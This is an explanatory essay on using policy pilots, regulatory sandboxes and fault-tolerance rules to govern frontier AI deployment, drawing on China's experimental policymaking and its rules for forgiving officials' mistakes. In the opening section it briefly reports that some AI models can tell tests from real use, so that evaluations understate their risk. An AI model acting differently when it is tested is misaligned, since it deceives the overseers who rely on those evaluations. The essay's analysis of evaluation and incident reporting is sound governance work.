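# Can Pilot Programs and Tolerance for Failure Safely Govern Frontier AI Deployment?

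## What pilots and tolerance for failure mean, and why they might suit AI

Policy pilots and tolerance for failure are two ways of making rules for something that nobody yet understands well. A policy pilot is a trial of a policy or technology in limited places, or with limited users, before a decision on wider use. Fault tolerance is the official Chinese term for reducing or waiving punishment for mistakes people make in good faith during reform or innovation. China has a long record of pilots and has official rules on fault tolerance. Governments now face a similar problem in making rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

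A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of a new model cannot discover all the harm it may do through laboratory tests, because some of that harm will appear only when people use the model for purposes and in settings the testers did not think of. The regulator therefore has to learn partly from real use, which also puts people in danger. It must decide how much use to allow, by whom, and what should happen to the developer when something goes wrong.

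Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the first half of this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They cite a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm or empathetic. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good test result harder to trust.

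A government that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed, but one that acts early may fix a useless or harmful rule in place. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo in *Agile Governance* that by the time regulators have finished the usual round of evidence, expert review and consultation, the technology has already changed. Xue's answer is to move fast and give up on being comprehensive. Official policy in China adds to the pressure to move. In 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, called for faster adoption of AI in almost every industry (*Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, 2025, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre).

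A pilot is a compromise between releasing a technology to everyone and holding it back. Some people use it while the regulator watches, in the hope that any damage will be small enough to repair.

### How a policy pilot works

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Shaoda Wang and David Yang describe the Chinese practice as trying out policies across regions, often over several rounds, before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. To see the steps in a smaller case, suppose a company wants to rent out electric scooters in a town that has never had them.

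The town council first chooses where to run the scooter trial, say in two neighbourhoods for six months. The choice affects what the council can learn, since a trial on wide, flat streets gives little idea of how scooters will do on steep, narrow ones. In 2026, China chose to start a pilot of AI ethics reviews in provincial-level regions that already had national pilot zones for the AI industry (China Daily, 2026).

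Next the council relaxes a rule by suspending the bylaw that bans motor vehicles from cycle paths, but it keeps the speed limit of 20 kilometres an hour. A pilot can also add a requirement, such as an ethics review. Then the council observes trips, injuries and brake faults. Much of the information it wants is in the company's repair records. AI regulators have the same difficulty, because developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but keep much of this private.

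At the end of the six months, the council extends the scheme, changes it and tries again, or stops it. Extending it to everyone is called the rollout. The council should decide beforehand which results would lead to which decision, because by the end of the trial the company has customers and the councillors who backed it want it to have worked. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes a similar decision in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that earlier tests had not, and the company paused access, changed its safeguards and restored limited access. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critical post on a discussion site for AI safety research, objected that the company had decided to resume using a standard that nobody had really formalised.

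Piloting an AI model differs from piloting scooters in two ways. A council can limit scooters to two neighbourhoods, but people can reach an online model from almost anywhere, so AI developers tend to limit who can use it instead. They release a model in stages to selected groups, or only through an online service that they control. A council can also collect the scooters when the trial ends, but developers cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They cannot end the trial once they release such a model. This seriously limits pilots in China in particular, because the policy that CSET translated puts special emphasis on open-source AI.

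### The terms, in scooters

Deployment means putting a system into operation and making it available to users in real settings. The scooter company deploys its scooters when it unlocks them for hire. If its staff rode them to work for a month beforehand, that was also deployment. AI developers likewise deploy models internally before the public can use them. Frontier AI means the most capable models, which are like the newest and fastest scooter on the market, whose handling on wet cobbles nobody has measured. Models lose the label as more capable ones appear.

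An incident is an event in which an AI system or other technology caused harm or escaped its intended limits. Examples are a scooter whose brakes fail, causing the rider to knock down a pedestrian, and a scooter that runs at 35 kilometres an hour because its speed limiter has broken. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when the brakes fail and the rider lands in a hedge. An event can be both, such as when a scooter exceeds its limit without hitting anyone.

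Organisations disagree about whether near misses should count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events in which an AI system nearly caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm. It uses a separate label, "hazard", for a credible danger that has not yet caused harm. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is one example.

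Near misses matter because a rider who ends up in a hedge learns the same thing about the brakes as one who hits a pedestrian, with much less harm. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) treats near misses as a valuable source of learning for this reason. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international banking rules already include near-miss data in risk management. AI has no widely adopted system for collecting such data, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

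A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules or penalties for a limited time. The council's six-month trial of scooters on cycle paths is a sandbox, provided that an inspector actually supervises it. (Engineers use "sandboxing" to mean the technical isolation of an AI system from the outside world.) A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from some penalty if it meets stated conditions. For example, the council might promise not to fine the company for any brake failure it reports within two days. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the losses from a failure. If the council pays the medical bills of injured pedestrians, the company may start to inspect its brakes monthly instead of weekly.

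### Four things a government can forgive

Calls for tolerance often leave open what the government would tolerate. Suppose a mechanic at the scooter company fits brake pads as the manual instructs, but the manual is wrong. The company has also set its scooters to run at 25 kilometres an hour, above the limit. One of them fails to stop and breaks a pedestrian's wrist, and the manager tells nobody. The council now has four separate things to punish or forgive: an honest mistake, a breach of a rule, a failure to report, and harm to a third party.

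Honest mistakes most deserve forgiveness. The mechanic could not easily have done better, so punishment would mostly teach mechanics not to report their mistakes. Honest mistakes are hard to tell from careless ones, and the Chinese Communist Party has its own tests for this, called the three distinctions.

The breach is harder to excuse, because the company chose it. Forgiving a breach makes sense mainly in exchange for information. Chinese competition authorities did this in a cartel case described in the law firm HSF Kramer's *China's first penalty against an individual in cartel case* (2025). The ringleader, Sine, received the maximum fine, 10% of its 2023 sales, but the authorities cut the fine by 80% because Sine had reported the conduct and supplied critical evidence. Sine therefore paid 2% of its sales, while the two other companies paid 4% of theirs, even though Sine had led the cartel.

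The council offers leniency so that the manager will report faults. A standing promise to forgive silence as well would give the manager no reason to report them, though a one-off amnesty might still reveal some old, hidden faults.

The council can waive its own fine, but the claim for compensation for the injured wrist belongs to the pedestrian, who took no part in the trial and may never have heard of it. This is the hardest of the four for AI. Many of the potential harms fall on third parties, as Bengio and colleagues observe, so companies may invest too little in preventing them, and it remains unclear who is legally liable. If a regulator and a developer agree to overlook such harms, the burden falls on people who had no say in the agreement. The regulator could instead waive the fine in return for a prompt report and still leave the developer to compensate anyone it hurt.

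### Forgiving officials and forgiving firms

In the scooter trial, both the transport official who approved it and the company that ran it can fail. China's fault tolerance, in its original sense, applies to officials, but Chinese regulators also forgive companies. For example, *China's Yangtze River Delta Region Updates Leniency Rules to Boost Business Environment* (Miao, 2026) reported that regulators in Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui had agreed on clearer rules for lighter penalties and exemptions, effective from February 2026.

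The case for leniency differs between officials and companies because they have different incentives. An official who approves a trial takes the blame if it fails and gets none of the revenue if it succeeds. The official therefore has good reason to refuse every trial, including useful ones, and tolerance for failure can correct this excess caution. (An official who expects a promotion from a successful trial needs less encouragement.) A company's customers and investors already urge it to go ahead, so leniency may increase a willingness to take risks that was already too high.

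News of a failure also has to pass through both the company and the official. If the council fines the company but forgives the official, the company has a reason to hide the brake fault, even though the official wants to know about it. If the council forgives the company but punishes the official, the company reports the fault, but the official has a reason to withhold the report. If both expect punishment, both have a reason to stay silent. A government that adopted only China's rules for officials would therefore leave AI developers, who hold most of the information, with the same reasons to withhold it.

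### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that people will report failures more openly if they are forgiven, so everyone can learn from them. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a lawyer in private practice told a Canadian parliamentary committee that they would "very seldom or never" suggest going forward to a regulator with the power to fine somebody directly, and that anyone who did would be very circumspect. Such silence is a problem in AI because automated monitoring does not catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

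*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that the reports help developers and regulators learn continuously, narrow the gap between what industry and government know, and let both coordinate on a remedy. It adds that some reporting systems encourage reports by accepting them anonymously or confidentially. Forgiveness is another inducement, and a regulator can offer either without the other. Xue's view of regulation also belongs on this side of the argument, since Xue wants regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies.

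The rival prediction is that forgiving failures makes companies less careful. Suppose that weekly brake inspections cost the scooter company €8,000 a year more than monthly ones, and that they prevent one failure a year that would bring a €10,000 fine. With the fine in place, the company inspects weekly. If the council waives the fine for every failure the company reports, switching to monthly inspections saves €8,000 a year, less any compensation the company owes and any harm to its reputation. AI developers also have a competitive reason to spend less on safety, since those that spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals, as Bengio and colleagues note. Waiving penalties removes one reason to spend the money anyway.

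Both predictions can be true at once. Under strict fines, the scooters might have 10 brake failures a year, of which the company reports 2. Under a safe harbour, the company might become less careful, have 15 failures and report 12. The council would then receive six times as many reports, but there would be 50% more failures, at least until somebody acted on the reports. Whether the town gains depends on how many later failures the reports help to prevent and how bad the five extra ones are. The trade-off is probably worth making for scooters, but that is much less clear for frontier AI, where a single failure could do more harm than the lessons from it would ever prevent.

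The council could also misread its own figures. A rise from 2 reports to 12 could mean that the company has become more candid or more careless. To tell which, the council needs a count of failures that does not depend on the company's willingness to report them, such as the local hospital's record of scooter injuries.

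## China's national policy pilots since 1980 and what they taught

The Chinese Communist Party ran policy pilots before it governed China. During the revolution of the 1940s, it redistributed land in selected regions first because it could not carry out such a complex reform everywhere at once. It adapted the method as it went. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun, two senior party leaders, made pilots a standard part of economic reform in the 1980s and 1990s. Many scholars have since credited the practice with part of China's economic rise. Whether it deserves the credit depends on how well the government could use pilots to learn which policies would work nationally.

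### From point to surface

Chinese officials call a trial site an "experimentation point" (*shidian*) and describe spreading a successful policy nationwide as going "from point to surface". Most later research builds on the work of the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann 2008) describes a process that makes local initiative legitimate while the central leadership keeps ultimate control. Local governments work out the details, and the centre decides which policies spread. *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (Heilmann 2009) adds that China was unusual in combining such extensive experimentation with long-term priorities.

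The economists Wang and Yang describe the usual steps in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021). A central ministry publishes general guidelines, sometimes together with other ministries or the State Council. It then assigns sites or, in about 40% of pilots, invites local governments to volunteer. Typically the ministry picks provinces, and the provincial governments pick cities or counties within them. Each site publishes its own plan. If the ministry likes the results, it may add further waves of sites, name some of them "demonstration zones" for others to copy, and finally issue a document that makes the policy national. If it does not, it stops expanding the pilot, usually without explicitly cancelling it, so other officials may never learn what went wrong.

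China's carbon market followed this route. In 2011 the government started trials of emissions trading in five cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, and in two provinces. All seven were among the most developed places in the country. The policy went national in 2021 after a single wave of trials.

A longer and more instructive pilot reformed county finances by letting provincial governments deal directly with counties, bypassing the prefectures (the tier of government between them). More than 1,100 counties joined between 2003 and 2013. Those in the first waves were much richer than the counties left out, but by 2007 the new entrants were poorer. Wang and Yang found that richer counties did better after joining and poorer ones did worse. They estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out if the government had extended the reform to every county. The government ended the pilot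 in 2015 without a rollout. Whatever its reasons, the decision was defensible, but the evidence for it existed only because the pilot had reached poorer counties. Data from the first two years alone would have shown mostly counties that benefited.

Some of the most important reforms started outside the ministries. Farmers and low-level officials began the land reform of the late 1970s, and local governments led the sale of small state firms in the 1990s. *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* (Chen, Li and Zhu, 2024) reports that such experiments went ahead without Beijing's endorsement and sometimes against its explicit prohibitions. The official process often takes over experiments that are already under way.

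Pilots can also serve to change minds rather than measure effects. From 1978 to the mid-1990s, Chinese policymakers repeatedly adjusted the budgets, bonuses and legal form of state enterprises but left their political protection in place. This got managers and officials used to new practices and weakened the opposition, so that deeper reform was possible once the Asian financial crisis and China's negotiations to join the World Trade Organization forced the government to act, though Heilmann accepts that the approach may look wasteful in narrow economic terms. A government that wants a pilot to win people over has a reason to hold it where the policy will look good, which makes the pilot a poor test of whether the policy works.

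### Wang and Yang's 633 pilots

Wang and Yang (2025) collected nearly every Chinese government document from 1980 to 2020 that used the terms for experimentation points or experimental zones. They grouped these 19,812 documents, 4,399 from the central government and 15,413 from local governments, into 633 pilots started by 98 central ministries and commissions. The average pilot lasted 2.25 years and had about 19 sites. The final version of the study appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy*, but the 2021 working paper has the fuller set of figures.

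Of the pilots that had finished, 53.9% became national policy. A failure rate of nearly half is a good sign, because a government that extended every trial would not be learning anything from them. The figure leaves out local experiments that never won central backing, so it covers only ideas the central government already thought promising.

For 30.7% of the pilots, the government had published a detailed rollout timetable before the trial began. These pilots were partly rehearsals, and 62.0% of them became national policy, compared with 36.2% of the others.

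### Richer places

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, tells ministries that trial sites should be "fairly representative". To see whether they were, Wang and Yang compared economic output per person at each pilot's sites with that of places that did not take part, using figures from the year before the trial. For city and county pilots, they compared only places in the same province.

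Wang and Yang found that test sites were richer than other places in 80.7% of pilots, compared with about half if ministries had chosen sites by lot. They also tested whether each gap was too large to put down to chance. The test flagged 50.5% of pilots, when random selection would have produced about 10%.

The skew toward richer sites was slightly greater for simple pilots run by one ministry than for complex ones. This counts against one innocent explanation, that richer places may have more capable administrations, because capability would matter most for complicated policies. The skew was also worse for policies without a rollout timetable, where the government had the most to learn, so it is hard to explain by ministries having already made up their minds and not needing fair sites.

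Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the skew to politicians' careers and connections. Local politicians who took part in a successful pilot had a 22.3% higher probability of promotion, but failed pilots brought no such benefit. Cities joined more pilots when their leaders were at a career stage where promotion was likely. Ministries also assigned 28.8% more pilots to a province when their new minister had previously worked there. The central government also tended to avoid places with recent protests.

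China followed the same pattern when it chose regions with established AI industries for its 2026 pilot of AI ethics reviews. These regions are a sensible choice because they have plenty to review, but a pilot there provides little evidence of how a region with few trained reviewers would cope.

### Extra effort

A local leader who hopes for promotion also has a reason to make the trial succeed. Wang and Yang looked for signs of this in county budgets, which they divided into six categories such as agriculture and infrastructure. When a county joined a pilot in one category, say agriculture, its spending in that category rose by about 5%, allowing for changes in the county's other spending and in spending on the same category elsewhere. The increase was larger where local leaders had stronger career incentives.

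When the same policies went national, places that had not taken part in the trial adopted them without a similar increase in funding. Budgets also capture only part of the effort, since they leave out things like a mayor's daily calls to the project office.

A made-up case shows how the choice of sites and the extra effort can inflate a result. Suppose a country has 1,000 counties, 250 rich and 750 poor. A reform raises annual growth by 2 percentage points in rich counties and does nothing in poor ones, so its true average effect is 0.5 points. The ministry runs its pilot in 10 counties, 8 of them rich, where the average effect is 1.6 points. Officials at all 10 sites spend extra money, which adds 0.4 points. The ministry measures an effect of 2.0 points, rolls out the reform nationwide, and gets about 0.5 points.

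The ministry could correct part of this error by weighting its results by the real shares of rich and poor counties. Its rich sites gained 2.4 points on average and its poor sites 0.4, so the weighted average is 0.9 points (a quarter of 2.4 plus three quarters of 0.4). This removes the error from favoring rich sites, but the estimate still includes the 0.4 points from extra effort. Three quarters of its weight also rests on just two poor counties, so one bad harvest could badly distort it. Choosing more poor counties at the start would be better.

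### Whether the centre made allowances

A biased trial does little damage if the people reading the results know about the bias. Wang and Yang tested this by looking for chance events that improved conditions at a trial site but had nothing to do with the policy.

One was land revenue. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland to other uses, and the amount depends partly on how much flat land they have and on national interest rates. When these outside factors doubled a site's land revenue in a given year, the policy being tried there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The other was a change of local leader after the trial had begun. If the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the old one's, the chance of a national rollout rose by 7.1 percentage points.

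These effects are modest, given that about half of all pilots went national anyway, but they should have been zero if the central government had fully discounted local luck.

The gap after rollout was much larger. Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller in the places that received it at rollout than at the trial sites. Places that resembled the trial sites gained more than others, so the process tended to favour regions that were already ahead. Effects would probably shrink somewhat even if the trial sites were representative and local officials tried no harder than usual, because a ministry that extends the policies with the best results will also tend to pick those whose results owed most to luck.

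Local governments also often run several trials at once. Shen, a climate policy researcher at Stanford University, points out that these trials interact, which makes it hard to tell which policy caused a result.

Wang and Yang's findings are a reason to discount good pilot results heavily, especially when the people reporting them expect to be promoted for success. The findings do not show that China would have done better without pilots, because Wang and Yang did not compare pilots with adopting policies nationally without a trial. A government that skips the trial learns nothing before it commits the whole country.

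### The dispute over the Xi years

Xi Jinping became leader of the party in late 2012, launched a campaign against corruption, and returned decisions to the centre under the slogan of "top-level design". Researchers disagree about how this affected pilots.

Many of them think it scared officials off. The political scientists Orion Lewis, Jessica Teets and Reza Hasmath argue that higher political risk has made local officials less willing to experiment. They think the effect depends on personality, with bold, "entrepreneurial" officials carrying on and cautious ones stopping. Wang and Yang's count of new national pilots is consistent with a decline. The number averaged fewer than 10 a year in the 1980s and 1990s, peaked at 76 in 2013, and had nearly halved by 2020. But Wang and Yang attribute at least part of the fall to many ministries taking direct control of their local branches, since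 ministries organised this way run fewer trials.

In *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, Heffer and Schubert (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They read the opening passages of over 3,000 regulations that ten city governments issued between 2010 and 2019, and counted the regulations that authorised, called for or built on trials. The share of regulations that did so dipped in every city at some point between 2012 and 2014, then recovered by 2016. Over the whole decade, it rose in nine of the ten cities.

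Heffer and Schubert's explanation is that experimenting has become compulsory. Earlier governments permitted local trials, and later rewarded them, but rarely punished officials for doing nothing. Under Xi, the party began to punish "inaction" in 2015. In 2019 it told evaluators not to give good appraisals to officials who lacked entrepreneurial spirit or were afraid of trouble. Heffer and Schubert say that officials who don't experiment can now face a one-vote veto, an appraisal rule under which one failure in a named area cancels an official's other achievements.

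They looked closely at two cities that wanted foreign investment. One was Foshan, a rich manufacturing city in the south. In 2013 the head of its commerce bureau, Zhou Zhitong, advertised for foreigners to work in local government, and asked for approval three months later. The next year, the Ministry of Commerce declared the city an example to others. Several of the officials involved won promotions at first, but their careers stalled when the scheme neither produced clear results nor spread nationwide.

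Ganzhou, a poorer inland city, was more careful. Its party secretary, Shi Wenqing, asked the central government for permission before offering tax breaks to foreign investors, and borrowed the policy from western China, where it was already in use. Foreign investment grew by about 10% a year after 2015. Shi was promoted in 2015 and came under investigation for corruption in 2020.

Heffer and Schubert acknowledge that two cities are too few to settle the question. Both cities did experiment, so neither can show what happens to an official who refuses. One of the researchers had also worked for Foshan as a foreign recruit, though without any part in the decisions. Their count of documents is also a limited measure, because officials under orders to innovate will write about innovation whether or not they try anything new. Xi complained in 2021 about experiments put on for show.

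A larger study, *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025), helps to reconcile the two sides. It uses 3.7 million documents to trace 115,679 policies between 2004 and 2020, including the many local ones that never became national pilots. Over the whole period, 82% of the policies that local governments carried out had begun locally. But after 2013, the share that came from the top rose by 30–40% (the study's two published accounts differ), and local governments became about twice as likely to copy central directives word for word.

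The rewards for officials changed too. According to the shorter account by Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), before 2013 an official who was one standard deviation more innovative than others had about 8% better prospects of promotion. Afterwards that advantage vanished, and officials who complied quickly and thoroughly with central orders gained a similar one. Top-down industrial policies were 18–22% less well matched to local conditions. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms because the central government had told them to.

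Under the old system, officials competing for the same promotions avoided copying each other's good ideas, and other places became about 40% less likely to adopt a policy once the politician who invented it moved on. Central control eased the first problem, but Luo and colleagues estimate that its economic costs were more than four times its benefits.

Together, these findings suggest that officials still produce plenty of trials, at least on paper, but have less reason to test their own ideas. Heffer and Schubert suspect that the quality of trials has fallen, even if the quantity has not, with more imitation and less invention. Liu and Huang (2025) are more optimistic in *Institutionalized trial and error*, a study of China's rural reform experimental zones, which are areas set aside for testing changes to rural policy. They argue that formal rules have made trials there more stable and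 accountable, and that the zones still serve as places to experiment.

An official who risks punishment both for running a failed trial and for running none will look for a trial that cannot fail. China's fault-tolerance rules are partly an attempt to reduce that pressure.

### Aviation, food and finance

Pilots can also go wrong when everyone involved wants them to work. *Explaining Policy Failure in China* (Yasuda, 2024) compares three sectors where trials once succeeded but later stopped solving problems. It draws on more than 200 interviews with regulators and people in the industries between 2013 and 2019. Yasuda built the study's explanation from these three cases, so they are better evidence of how pilots fail than of how often they fail.

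After a series of crashes, China's civil aviation regulator tested safety checklists and foreign training programmes, slowed the industry's growth, and brought accident rates well below the world average. It then tried to reduce delays, which averaged 43 minutes compared with 27 worldwide. In 2013 it let planes at eight airports take off before they had a confirmed landing slot. This improved departure times by moving the wait into the air, and as the trial expanded, planes circled their destinations for hours.

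Aircrew and air traffic controllers might have offered useful ideas for reducing delays, but the regulator had made flying safe through strict central control and punishment. Boeing's chief adviser in China told Yasuda that aircrew would not talk about problems during taxiing, take-off or landing because they knew they would be fired. Air traffic controllers turned down chances to use restricted airspace for similar reasons. The regulator also could not test the change airlines most wanted, because the armed forces controlled at least 70% of the airspace.

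In food safety, China ran too many separate trials. Local agencies set up model production zones, where farmers followed the same rules and were easy to inspect. By 2007 there were 24,600 production bases certified as hazard-free. Each zone could work well alone, but their standards clashed once food began to move across the country. Officials in Ningxia would not test a greenhouse design that had succeeded in Shandong, because they hoped to make their own design the national model. In 2006, Shanghai and other major cities closed their markets to Shandong's farmed fish after carcinogens were found in farmed turbot from the province. The provinces disagreed about what counted as safe, and the central government did not step in.

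Financial regulators, by contrast, struggled to tell what a trial had shown. In 2009 they opened ChiNext, a stock market in Shenzhen for young technology companies. They relaxed the profit requirement for listing but still required state approval for every company. When the results were disappointing, they could not tell whether the state had been too strict or the entry rules too loose. They launched a second market in 2012 with a similar mix of rules, and it also failed.

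A third attempt, Shanghai's STAR Market, opened in 2019 after Xi unexpectedly announced it. It gave the stock exchange more control over listings and relied on companies to disclose more information. The securities regulator doubted this would suit a market full of small investors, who might not understand the disclosures. The government nevertheless extended the rules to ChiNext in 2020. By August 2021, concerns about weak businesses had led the regulator to freeze or stop more than 40% of planned listings.

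Regulators could have avoided some of these failures by designing the pilots better. They could have linked the result on ChiNext to a cause if they had changed one rule at a time, and they would have noticed the circling planes sooner if they had measured delays on arrival as well as departure. The turbot dispute would have been harder to avoid, because a trial inside one province cannot show what will happen when that province's rules interact with another's.

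### What pilots catch and what they miss

Pilots are best at catching mistakes that happen often, appear quickly and stay local. If a new permit form confuses every shopkeeper in town, officials will know within a week. The county finance reform did subtler damage, but it did so in many poor counties at once, and the trial included enough of them for the pattern to show.

Rare disasters are much harder for a pilot to catch. An average Chinese pilot has about 19 sites and lasts 2.25 years, which gives about 43 years of experience in total if every site runs for the whole period. Suppose a policy causes a disaster at any given site once in 1,000 years on average. The chance that the pilot passes without one is 0.999 to the power of 43, or about 96%. If the government then extends the policy to all of China's 2,853 counties, it should expect nearly three disasters a year.

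A pilot like this with no disasters rules out very little. By a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing bad happens in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For 43 site-years, that is about 7% a year at each site, which would mean about 200 disasters a year across the whole country.

The real position is worse because trial sites are richer than other places, spend more on making the trial work, and are less likely to have had recent unrest. Each of these differences could prevent accidents during the pilot that would happen after the rollout. A longer trial in more varied places would help, but the government would need 1,000 site-years, or more than 50 years at 19 sites, to expect even one disaster of this kind.

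Some disasters cannot happen in a small trial. A financial panic requires many interconnected investors and lenders, which is one reason China's online lending platforms were hard to judge while they were small.

Counting near misses would partly solve the problem, because they are more common than disasters. If there were 30 near misses for every disaster in the example above, the same 43 site-years would have about a 73% chance of producing at least one near miss. But the regulator would learn of it only if somebody reported it, and the aircrew in Yasuda's account expected to lose their jobs for making such reports.

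## China's rules for forgiving officials' mistakes

Chinese cities began promising to forgive failed reforms about ten years before Xi Jinping extended the promise to officials nationwide. Shenzhen, the country's first special economic zone, made this promise law in 2006. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Promotion of Reform* (2006) let officials test a complicated reform in part of an area or in a single organisation. They had to assess the results during the trial and at the end, and publish the assessment. For major reforms that affected the public interest, an outsider with no stake in the outcome had to assess the results. The city's reform office could demand changes to a reform, or stop it, if the results strayed from the reform's goals.

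The law set three conditions for officials to avoid an investigation when their reforms fell short: they had followed the required procedure, sought no private gain, and not colluded with others to harm the public. The drafters probably meant officials to meet all three. The city's English translation requires only "one of" them, which, read literally, would protect a corrupt official who had followed the procedure. But the same law requires an investigation of anyone who seeks private gain in the name of reform.

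In August 2010 Wuhan's government approved a similar clause for its Donghu high-tech zone. It exempted people responsible for failed reforms if they had not profited personally and had fulfilled their duties. Beijing Review (2010) reported that supporters thought intolerance of failure had slowed reform, while critics worried that a few leaders would abuse the exemption. One newspaper commentator, Fan Zijun, liked the clause because with written rules, people would know the limits in advance, so nobody could dispute a later reward or punishment. The later national rules are much less precise than Fan hoped.

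### Xi's three distinctions

In June 2013 Xi promised lifelong accountability for officials who made decisions on a whim and moved on, leaving the debts behind. By January 2016 Xi was also promising protection. In a speech to provincial and ministerial leaders, reprinted in Xi (2026), *让愿担当、敢担当、善担当蔚然成风*, a collection of remarks on taking responsibility, Xi told the Party to separate forgivable mistakes from punishable violations in three ways. These are the three distinctions. (The names in the left-hand column are shorthand, not the Party's.)

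| Test | Mistakes to forgive | Violations to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Errors in carrying out reform that come from inexperience or from being the first to try something | Breaking Party discipline or the law knowingly |
| Prohibition | Errors in exploratory trials that higher authorities have not yet clearly restricted | Breaking discipline or the law by carrying on after higher authorities have explicitly forbidden it |
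| Motive | Unintentional errors made while promoting development | Breaking discipline or the law for private gain |

Each test compares two extremes and leaves out the cases in between. An official who knowingly breaks a minor rule for the public good fails the experience test but did not act for private gain, and Xi did not say which test should take precedence.

None of the three tests measures how careful the official was. Suppose the transport official in the scooter town approves the trial without reading the engineers' report on the brakes. The official has never run such a trial, nobody has forbidden it, and the official wants to improve transport. All three tests favour forgiveness, even though reading the report would have taken ten minutes and prevented the accident.

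The prohibition test is also most lenient for the technologies the government understands least. Higher authorities can only restrict dangers they have thought of, so an official who approves a trial of a very new technology will rarely be violating a prohibition. That is reasonable for a new kind of business licence, but it is a weak safeguard for frontier AI, where unforeseen dangers are a large part of the worry.

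### The 2018 opinion

The General Office of the Party's Central Committee turned Xi's remarks into a national policy document, published in May 2018. Xiamen University's *机关党支部理论学习参考* (2018), a study pack for Party members, contains the full text and an interview with an official from the Organisation Department, which manages Party personnel. The official called the policy document the first central rule on fault tolerance. Local bodies had already written their own rules. For example, Northwest University of Political Science and Law's *西北政法大学干部鼓励激励、容错纠错、能上能下实施办法* (2021) revises rules the university adopted for its managers in June 2017.

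The Party wanted officials to start taking decisions again. According to China Policy's *new central guidelines on model officials*, many had chosen to do nothing during Xi's first term because they feared corruption investigations. The Organisation Department official said more mildly that the anti-corruption campaign had curbed misconduct, but a small number of officials were now slow or idle.

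The opinion repeats the three distinctions almost word for word. One small change is that the prohibition test no longer mentions "higher authorities", which leaves it unclear whose prohibition counts. Party committees at each level decide whether to forgive a mistake, together with discipline inspectors and personnel departments. They are supposed to consider six things:

- the official's motive and attitude
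- the objective conditions
- the procedure and method
- the nature and seriousness of the mistake
- its consequences
- how far the official recovered the losses

The opinion does not assign weights to these factors. Its passage on tolerance also contains no procedure for officials to apply for forgiveness and no right to appeal a refusal.

Forgiven officials should receive objective appraisals and fair treatment in promotions. In practice, local authorities also reduce or waive disciplinary penalties. Officials still have to correct their mistakes, and the General Office warned against using tolerance as a "protective umbrella" for misconduct. Xinhua's *China introduces measures to motivate officials* (2018) reported that the Party would also severely punish people who intentionally defamed officials. This could protect reformers from malicious complaints, but it might also discourage honest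 ones.

None of the six factors is whether the official reported the mistake, which is a serious gap for a government that wants to hear about failures. A generous committee might count candour under "attitude", but an official cannot rely on that. An official who recovers losses quietly gets as much credit for it as one who tells everybody what went wrong. In *Breaking the "Dishwashing Effect" to Better Motivate Responsibility and Action*, a 2025 article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, Shen Guohua likewise recommended leniency for officials who take the initiative to remedy problems, without mentioning disclosure. The opinion also has nothing like Shenzhen's old requirement for independent, published assessments of major reforms, which would have revealed some failures whether or not the officials wanted to discuss them.

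Local authorities have added some detail. In 2022 the city of Huainan told its auditors to be cautious about penalising conduct that conflicted with existing rules if it fitted the direction of reform, was meant to serve the public, followed collective discussion and had real results (Huainan Audit Bureau's *关于全面落实“三个区分开来”要求建立审计容错免责机制实施意见（试行）* (2022)). The last condition is odd in a policy on mistakes, because an official whose reform failed could not meet it.

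Collective discussion is a sensible condition, but officials can fake it. The Star's *Corrupt Chinese officials hold sham votes to approve projects, state media warns* (2025) summarised a report in Banyuetan, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, about local officials who told subordinates in advance how to vote and held sham public consultations. A committee that sees only the minutes would struggle to tell decisions made this way from honest ones.

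### Xie and the air defence inspection

A case from Huai'an, a city in Jiangsu province, shows how loosely a local authority may apply the tests. The China Daily report *Official in Jiangsu empowered by 'fault tolerance'* (Cang, 2025) identifies the official only as Xie.

In June 2023 the construction company for a new logistics and e-commerce park asked for a civil air defence inspection. (Chinese cities require many new buildings to include underground shelters.) The project could not go through standard approval because it lacked some technical indicators for its second phase. Xie proposed approving it in stages if the company promised to fix the deficiencies later. This let the first phase get its construction permit, moved the project forward by three months and saved the company more than 2 million yuan (about $279,000). The company then supplied the missing material, and the inspection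 was complete by September.

The discipline inspection commission of Huai'an's Qingjiangpu district concluded that Xie had violated regulations to speed up a key project and help a business, and it found no evidence of personal gain. It granted Xie fault tolerance, and Xie was promoted.

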